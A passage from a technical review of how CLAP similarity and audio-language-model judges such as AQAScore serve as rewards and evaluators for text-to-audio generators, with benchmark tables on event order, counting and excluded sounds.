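The generator learns to make the second clip more likely and the third less likely, although the third has the right order. If two of the clips had instead lacked the car and scored 0.30, and the other two had scored 0.44, the advantages would have been −1 and +1. So a little hiss in one group changes the advantages about as much as a missing car does in another. The division also magnifies the effect of order, but that effect is still only one-sixth as large as the hiss's.

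### Can the score teach order?

Using CLAP scores as a reward may not teach a generator to follow the order of events in a prompt. If the score barely distinguishes the right order from the wrong one, and the generator learns only from differences in score between clips for the same prompt, it gets little or no reliable signal about order.

Much of the evidence that CLAP misses order comes from tests with one clip and two captions. A reward compares several clips with one prompt, so CompA's audio score is more relevant. That score can be used to estimate roughly how often CLAP would score the right clip highest, although no study has published such an estimate.

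Take two clips with the same sounds in opposite orders, and two prompts that each describe one of them. Let $b$ be the share of such items in which the score ranks the clips correctly under both prompts, and $w$ the share in which it ranks them wrongly under both. In the remaining items the same clip scores higher under both prompts, so one ranking is right and the other is wrong. The share of correct rankings is therefore

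$$b+\frac{1-b-w}{2}=\frac12+\frac{b-w}{2}$$

Ghosh and colleagues report an audio score of 9.25% for LAION-CLAP on order, which gives $b$. They don't report $w$, but $w$ can't be negative, so CLAP would choose the right winner at most 54.6% of the time. If $w$ equaled $b$, CLAP would be right only half the time.

The figure is approximate because 100 of the 400 items have three clips and are harder to pass. An audio score of 9.25% means the model passed 37 items. Even if all 37 were among the 300 items with two clips, $b$ for those items would be 12.3% and the limit would be 56.2%.

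Two other results are close to this estimate. When Yuan and colleagues gave LAION-CLAP one caption and two clips, it scored the clip with the right order higher 53.2% of the time. For pairs of generated clips from the RELATE collection, its scores matched listeners' rankings by event order in about 55% of cases. These results support the premise that CLAP barely distinguishes the two orders, though generated clips for one prompt may differ less from each other than CompA's recordings do.

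Only the differences between clips' scores matter in best-of-N selection and in GRPO with only a CLAP reward, because adding the same amount to every score would change neither the ranking nor the advantages. CRPO also trains the model to reproduce the winner, but the score still determines which clip wins. If the score ignores order, winners will have the right order about as often as the generator's other clips. Score differences are not all that matters when the winner and the loser come from different prompts, or when the reward includes other terms.

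A ranking that is right 55% of the time still contains some information, and much of the noise would average out over 20,000 pairs, but the ranking would push the generator only weakly. If the wrong labels occurred at random and a share $p$ were right, the first term of the CRPO loss would be lowest at the margin $m$ where $\sigma(m)=p$. That margin is 0.19 for $p$ = 0.546 and 2.9 for $p$ = 0.95, about 16 times as large. The errors probably aren't random, though, so the generator may learn to produce whatever causes them, such as a louder dog.

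### Order before and after training

Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, measured how such training affects event order. They tested TangoFlux before and after its five rounds of CRPO. They also trained the pre-CRPO version with one round of DPO on CLAP-ranked pairs, a method they call CLAP-DPO.

The audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B judged whether each clip contained all the sounds in the prompt and, if it did, whether they came in the right order. On a sample of generated clips, its judgments agreed with people's 89.8% of the time on which sounds were present and 93.5% on order. The prompts in S3Bench, the last set in the table, each tell a short story in sounds.

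| Prompts | All sounds present: before | CLAP-DPO | CRPO | Right order if all present: before | CLAP-DPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 84.8% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 85.2% | 87.9% | 85.7% |
| Two sounds | 77.9% | 82.1% | 85.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Three sounds | 48.3% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| Four sounds | 24.0% | 31.0% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| S3Bench | 43.7% | 51.7% | 57.0% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |

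Training on CLAP scores made the generator include more of the requested sounds, with gains of up to 13 points. Its performance on event order rose or fell by about three points at most. One would expect this from a reward that depends on which sounds are present and hardly at all on their order.

The comparison may slightly understate the effect on order, because more clips contain all their sounds after training, and the additional ones may come from harder prompts. But the same generator improved much more with the same kind of training when an audio-language model chose the winning and losing clips. Its order accuracy for three sounds rose from 67.9% to 79.6%. The model that chose the pairs and the one that judged the results are both versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, which could explain some of that gain, but the gain suggests that the generator still had room to improve.

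Users can benefit from a CLAP reward even if the model learns nothing about order from it. For prompts with three sounds, the share of clips with all three in the right order rose from 32.8% to 40.0% after CRPO. The whole gain came from fewer missing sounds, since order got slightly worse among clips that contained all three. After CLAP-DPO, listeners' average relevance rating rose from 3.39 to 3.55 out of 5, but only three people rated the clips.

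On easy prompts, even a reward that measured event order perfectly would provide little training signal. Before CRPO, TangoFlux got the order right in 92.4% of the complete clips with two sounds. If its clips were independent, all five clips in a group would have the right order about two-thirds of the time, and they would then all receive the same score for order.

### Tango 2's reordered prompts

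*Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tried to supply the missing information about order through the prompts. It took captions with words such as "before", "after" and "then" and used GPT-4 to write versions with the events in a different order. The generator Tango then made one clip from the original caption and another from an altered one. *Tango 2* treated the clip from the original caption as the winner and the other as the loser.

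In this design, the order information comes from the prompts instead of the CLAP score, so it is reliable only if the generator follows them. Kuan and colleagues found that Tango 2, the model this training produced, got the order right in 68.6% of complete clips with two sounds. If the original Tango did equally well, a caption and its exact reverse would produce a winner with the right order and a loser with the wrong one in 47% of pairs, and the opposite in 10%. In the rest, both clips would have the same order. Among pairs that differ in order, about 83% would have the correct label, far better than the estimate for CLAP.

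The altered captions were less exact than this. Majumder and colleagues print five GPT-4 versions of "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off". Two reverse the order, and two replace a sound or the speaker. The fifth, "The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice", still describes the original order.

Majumder and colleagues then filtered the pairs with two LAION-CLAP checkpoints. They kept a pair only if the winner scored at least 0.45 with one checkpoint and 0.60 with the other, and led the loser by at least 0.05 and 0.08 respectively. This filter removes many poor clips, but it may also have removed many of the pairs that differed only in order, because a difference in order alone would probably rarely produce such a lead. The final dataset, Audio-Alpaca, has 15,025 pairs, of which 4,752 came from the reordered prompts. In those 4,752 pairs the winner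 led by 0.191 on average, almost the same as the 0.193 for the whole set.

Majumder and colleagues measured order and counts on AudioTime:

| | Order error | Count error |
|---|---|---|
| Tango | 0.882 | 1.611 |
| Tango 2 without reordered prompts | 0.880 | 1.577 |
| Tango 2 | 0.870 | 1.548 |

They describe the improvement in timing as major, but the order error fell by only 1.2 percentage points, and most of that drop came from the reordered prompts. An error rate of 0.87 is far worse than guessing between two orders, so the measure probably also penalises missing or undetected sounds. The count error stayed close to the score of about 1.5 that a silent clip would get.

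Listeners' relevance ratings did not improve much more for prompts that describe timing either. The average rose by 0.32 points, from 3.67 to 3.99, for those prompts and by 0.28 points for the others.

Wang and colleagues got a more favourable result when they trained another generator, Make-An-Audio 2, on Audio-Alpaca with DPO. On 100 long prompts with about four sounds each, their automatic order score stayed at 0.03 out of 1, but two listeners preferred the trained model's order in 64% of comparisons. The automatic score may have missed a real improvement, since its correlation with human judgments of order is only 0.52. However, the listeners also preferred the trained model for including the right sounds (65%) and for sound quality (59%), and a clip with fewer missing sounds may well seem better ordered.

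### "No thunder"

For exclusions, the score may push the generator in the wrong direction, which is worse than a weak reward. In Kuan and Lee's test, LAION-CLAP gave a higher average score to the clips that contained the excluded sound. If a generator makes several clips for "rain, with no thunder", any that contain thunder would therefore tend to score higher. CRPO would then choose them as winners more often, GRPO would give them a higher advantage, and the generator could learn to add thunder when asked to leave it out.

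Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with a different reward. They trained a generator of instrumental music on clips labelled with preference scores, so that they could later request music with a high score. The model that produced the scores uses features from CLAP and another music model. When they calculated the scores from recordings that still had vocals, the scores partly reflected whether someone was singing. The generator learned to insert vocal-like sounds, and its output became less like real instrumental music. Calculating the scores from the instrumental parts alone largely avoided this.

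None of the before-and-after comparisons described here tests prompts that exclude a sound, so the harm to prompts like "no thunder" is inferred from the scores. It may also be limited in practice. TangoFlux takes its training prompts from AudioCaps, and if those captions rarely say what is absent, CRPO would seldom reward a clip for containing a sound the prompt excludes. To test for the harm directly, researchers could generate clips for "rain" and for "rain, with no thunder" before and after training, then have listeners count how many contain thunder.

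### Other ways to learn order

A generator can learn event order without being rewarded for it. Tango and TangoFlux encode prompts with FLAN-T5, a language model, so they don't depend on CLAP's text vector as AudioLDM does. AudioLDM's timing improved when Yuan and colleagues used T-CLAP with it. TangoFlux could already order two sounds well before CRPO, so it must have learned this from captioned recordings. A reward that doesn't depend on order creates little pressure to unlearn it, and Kuan and colleagues' results show no consistent decline.

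Adding other terms to the reward can help too, but only if they measure what CLAP misses. Gu and colleagues' KL and FAD terms are unlikely to help much with order, because a tagger would give similar labels to a clip with its events in reverse order, and FAD compares whole sets of clips. The KL term could help with "no thunder" if the reference recording has no thunder, because the divergence would rise if the tagger detected thunder in the generated clip. For order, the reward needs a term that depends on when each sound starts, such as the score from Wang and colleagues' program for separating sounds.

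## Scoring with audio-language models that answer questions

CLAP encodes the clip and the caption separately. An audio-language model, such as Qwen2.5-Omni or Audio Flamingo 3, processes them together and can relate "then" or "before" to specific moments in the recording. Researchers have begun to use these models to judge whether a clip fits a description. This helps only if the model answers a question. WAVE-7B, which derives from a similar model but compares vectors, still ranked clips that contained an excluded sound higher.

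### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

In January 2026, Kuan and colleagues proposed AQAScore. They give the model a clip and the question "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the caption and a request to answer yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, and AQAScore uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For a clip $a$, a caption $t$ and the resulting question $q(t)$, the score is

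$$\text{AQAScore}(a,t)=\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid a,q(t))}{p(\text{Yes}\mid a,q(t))+p(\text{No}\mid a,q(t))}$$

Suppose a clip contains a dog and then a car. Given the correct caption, the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "No", with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or 0.80. If the reversed caption results in 0.36 for "Yes" and 0.24 for "No", its score is 0.60. The model would answer "Yes" to both captions, but the score ranks the correct one higher.

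The question is a little ambiguous, because "Yes" would be a defensible answer even for a clip in which the car comes first. That clip does contain the sound events described by "a dog barks, then a car passes". Kuan and colleagues tried several other wordings, and the results changed little.

Using the probabilities works better than having the model write down a rating. On RELATE, the collection of generated clips with human relevance ratings, AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a correlation of 0.544 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.435 for the same model's written ratings and 0.397 for those of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of these are within the range of the LAION-CLAP checkpoints. One reason may be that written ratings often tie.

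AQAScore therefore needs the model's probabilities. Kuan and colleagues could not get these for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4-Audio, so they could not calculate the score with either.

### Results on CompA

The table compares AQAScore with CompA-CLAP, a CLAP model trained on reordered captions. Audio Flamingo 3 comes in a base version, one tuned for reasoning and one tuned for chat.

| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attributes: text | Attributes: audio | Attributes: group |
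|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0% | 52.0% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.0% | 35.0% | 25.3% | 30.0% | 23.4% | 14.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, base | 51.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 41.3% | 33.7% | 18.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, reasoning | 42.3% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 11.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, chat | 24.0% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 4.1% |
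| CompA-CLAP | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Random similarities | 19.7% | 19.7% | 12.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

A model that is insensitive to order has an expected text score of at most 50%, so Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score of 67.0% shows that it uses order. It had no training designed for CompA. Its group score is still about half the human level.

The attribute results are less convincing. The text score of 44.2% is no higher than CompA-CLAP's and is below 50%, so it does not prove that the model links properties to the right sounds. The group score is about 10 points higher than CompA-CLAP's but far below the human score of 79.8%.

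Replacing CLAP with an audio-language model can make an evaluation worse, depending on the model. Only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B beats CompA-CLAP's group score for order, and the chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 is close to random on the same items. The chat version also did worse than every LAION-CLAP checkpoint on RELATE, with a correlation of 0.300. Kuan and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for chat may distort the probabilities AQAScore relies on, but they did not test this.

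Even with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AQAScore is only slightly better than CLAP at judging overall relevance. Given two generated clips that people had rated at least two points apart, AQAScore scored the higher-rated one above the other 77.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best LAION-CLAP checkpoint. The difference was larger on three-sound prompts from another collection, at 67.8% compared with 61.9%.

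### When the answer comes from the caption

The main objection to using audio-language models as judges is that they may answer from expectations based on the text rather than from the recording. In Cheng and Lerch's music test, Qwen2-Audio, an older model, was almost as accurate without the recording as with it. It was not reliably above chance on the pairs of mixes where such expectations give no advantage.

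The model can have similar accuracy both times while making different choices. Cheng and Lerch used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the choices matched. Kappa compares how often two sets of choices agree with how often they would agree by chance. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they are identical.

| Property | Accuracy from captions alone | Accuracy with audio | With audio, where the captions-only choice was right | With audio, where it was wrong | Kappa |
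|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 68.2% | 63.9% | 65% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Lead role | 67.9% | 72.0% | 86% | 42% | 0.46 |
| Order of entry | 57.3% | 69.0% | 92% | 38% | 0.57 |

For order of entry, unrelated choices would agree on 52.8% of the pairs (0.573 × 0.690 + 0.427 × 0.310). Qwen2-Audio repeated 92% of its correct choices and 62% of its wrong ones, so it agreed with itself on 79.2% (0.573 × 0.92 + 0.427 × 0.62). Kappa is then (0.792 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or 0.56, which matches the published 0.57 apart from rounding.

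A model that relied on the recording would not tend to repeat the mistakes it makes from the captions alone. High agreement between its choices with and without the audio is therefore a sign of a text prior, even where the audio raised accuracy by 12 points. Some of the agreement could have another cause, since recordings that fit a plausible caption may also be easier to recognise. For timbre, adding the audio lowered accuracy but made the choices almost independent of those made from the captions alone.

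A text prior does more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose a judge's log-odds of "Yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No") are the sum of a text prior and the evidence from the audio. In this invented example, the prior is +2 for "a dog barks, then a car passes" and −2 for the reverse. A clip with the right order adds 0.5, and one with the wrong order subtracts 0.5. The scores are:

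| | Dog-first clip | Car-first clip |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog barks, then a car passes" | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| "A car passes, then a dog barks" | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The judge scores the first caption higher for both clips, so it fails CompA's text test. But for each caption, it still scores the right clip higher. When a generator makes several clips for one prompt, the text prior is the same for all of them, so it does not change their ranking. The prior can mislead someone who compares scores across prompts, because a generator could get a low score for correctly producing an unusual sound scene.

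On CompA's order items, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a higher text score than audio score. A strong text prior, meaning a preference for one caption whatever the audio, would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so differences between the recordings probably cause more of its errors. The chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 has a lower text score than audio score, which would fit a stronger text prior.

### Order and counts in newer models

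Several teams have asked audio-language models about order and counts directly. The Indian Institute of Science's *Can Audio–Language Models Reason Over Time?* describes TREA, a 2025 test with 600 multiple-choice questions. The three models tested, including Qwen2-Audio, scored far below people. The models did better on order than on duration and counting, but TREA's counting questions are about how many different sounds are present, not how often one sound occurs.

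In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October. They placed short sounds in ten-second clips and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound came before another or whether a sound occurred more than a given number of times.

| Model | Order | Number of occurrences | Presence of a sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 31.2% | 42.0% | 73.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.1% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
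| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 63.5% | 58.5% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.9% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.3% | 92.9% | 73.6% |

The paper gives 50% as the level for random guessing, but "No" is the right answer more often than "Yes". Based on the benchmark's totals, a model that always answered "No" would be right on 68.4% of the order and counting questions combined. Qwen3-Omni scores far above that level on counting (92.9%) but only slightly above it on order (73.3%). Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best model on CompA, scores below it on both.

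Morais and colleagues also edited some clips so that the correct answer changed, for example by reversing two sounds or repeating one. Qwen3-Omni changed its answer in 45.9% of these cases and Audio Flamingo Next in 22.8%. This is strong evidence that the models' answers often don't follow the audio. AQAScore could do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the probability of "Yes" can move in the right direction without changing the answer.

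To find which parts of a clip affected an answer, the team silenced half-second pieces and measured how the probabilities changed. For about 70% of wrong answers, and almost the same share of all answers, the relevant sounds had more influence than their length alone would predict. The models seem to use the relevant sounds but often infer the wrong answer from them.

The results on presence also matter for exclusions such as "rain without thunder", which one could check by asking whether the clip contains thunder and accepting the clip if the answer is "No". On average, the five models correctly confirmed a sound that was present only 64.3% of the time, so this check might accept about a third of the clips with thunder. They correctly answered "No" for absent sounds 81% of the time, partly because most of them tend to answer "No".

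*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) required models to give an exact count. Each clip had one to eight percussive sounds, and the models had to work out from five labelled examples that the label was the number of sounds. Chance accuracy is 12.5%.

| Model | Percussive sounds only | With animal sounds added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.3% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 36.0% | 26.0% |
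| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 20.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Some errors may come from misunderstanding the task, which probably explains why Qwen2-Audio scored below chance. But Qwen3-Omni's drop when animal sounds were added shows that its counting is fragile, which matters for scoring generated sound scenes because most contain more than one kind of sound. All five models were close to chance at estimating how many seconds a burst of noise lasted.

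Listing every time a sound occurs is even harder. In *TAG-Bench*, Dai, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 systems on recordings of up to 20 minutes. For queries that matched several stretches of a recording (four on average), Step-Audio-R1 returned the right number of stretches most often, at 13.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Step-Audio-R1 also returned too many stretches for a third of the queries with a single match, so some of its correct counts may be luck. These low figures don't rule out reliable counting in short clips, since the systems had to find each occurrence in a much longer recording and report its times.

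The newest hosted models are improving quickly. On the *MuLA-Bench* questions about the order and timing of events, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.7%, compared with 39.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.1% for Qwen3-Omni. However, 89% of these questions are about what people say in long recordings, and Qwen3-Omni could take in only the first 40 minutes. A model could do well by following speech, without being able to tell whether a bark came before a car. A test such as CompA would show more directly whether these models are better judges of generated sound.

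### Resonate and the "Yes" probability as a reward

In March 2026, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni's probability of "Yes" as a reward to train Resonate, a text-to-audio generator with 470 million parameters. They first trained the generator on about 3.7 million captioned clips, then used this reward in 1,000 steps of GRPO, which compares clips made for the same prompt. They took the prompts from AudioCaps and generated 24 clips for each prompt.

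They also trained a version with a CLAP reward and tested both on 1,500 prompts, many of which describe several sounds in sequence or at once. They calculated the final AQAScore with Qwen3-Omni to reduce the risk that the generator had only learned to score well with one judge model.

| Reward | CLAP score | AQAScore | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.923 |
| CLAP | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.063 |
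| AQAScore | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.064 |

Each reward did best on its own measure. The CLAP reward also produced about 70% of the improvement in AQAScore, so CLAP could also detect much of what the judge rewarded, probably the presence of the right sounds. Ten experts gave the final model an average relevance rating of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.37 before GRPO and 3.66 for TangoFlux, but they did not rate the version trained with CLAP.

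Li and colleagues report no separate results for order or counts, so the improvement could come entirely from fewer missing sounds. The earlier experiment with TangoFlux provides better evidence on order, because TangoFlux improved at ordering three sounds when an audio-language model chose its training pairs. A gain in counting seems less likely, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did poorly on the counting questions from Morais and colleagues. A judge with Qwen3-Omni's ability might give a more useful reward for counts, at least in clips without many other sounds.

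In the TangoFlux experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B agreed with people about the order of sounds 93.5% of the time, but it scored only 63.5% on the order questions in *TRACE*. The difference may be partly because most of the generated clips that contained all the requested sounds had them in the right order. If 85% of the clips in a sample have the right order, a judge that approves every clip agrees with people 85% of the time.

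### Combining a judge with CLAP

*CAF-Score* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines CLAP similarity with a grade from an audio-language model. This model, the judge, grades how well the text fits the audio from 0 to 1. The grade is averaged over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, which avoids most ties. The final score is 0.8 times the CLAP score plus 0.2 times the grade. On the main part of BRACE, which compares captions, the best combination agreed with people 73.1% of the time, against 68.6% for its CLAP model alone and 68.3% for its judge alone. The paper does not test reversed captions, but the judge's grade could decide those despite its low weight. If CLAP scores the wrong caption 0.01 higher and the judge grades the correct one 0.10 higher, the correct caption wins by 0.012.

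Two judges from November 2026 change how the model produces its score. *Dahlia* (2026) describes a learned method for combining the probabilities of different ratings, and the judge in *CoTTAGE* (2026) writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 5.

### Cost per clip

Lee and colleagues measured about 0.28 seconds per call to Qwen3-Omni on an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor when scoring one clip at a time. AQAScore should take slightly less with the same model, because it uses only the probabilities for one word. A judge that writes out its reasoning will take longer. CLAP runs only two much smaller encoders and can reuse stored clip vectors.

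At 0.28 seconds per call, the cost depends on how many clips need a score:

| Task | Clips to score | Time, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 15 clips | 15 | 4 seconds |
| Evaluating a generator on 1,500 prompts | 1,500 | 7 minutes |
| Searching a library of 10,000 clips | 10,000 | 47 minutes per query |
| One round of TangoFlux's preference training | 100,000 | 7.8 hours |

Scoring clips in batches or on several processors would shorten these times. Lee and colleagues warn that judges may require too much computation to serve as training rewards, but Resonate shows that the computation is manageable for a small generator. For evaluation, a score that responds to order is well worth seven minutes. In a search, the judge would take about six seconds to check only CLAP's 20 best matches.
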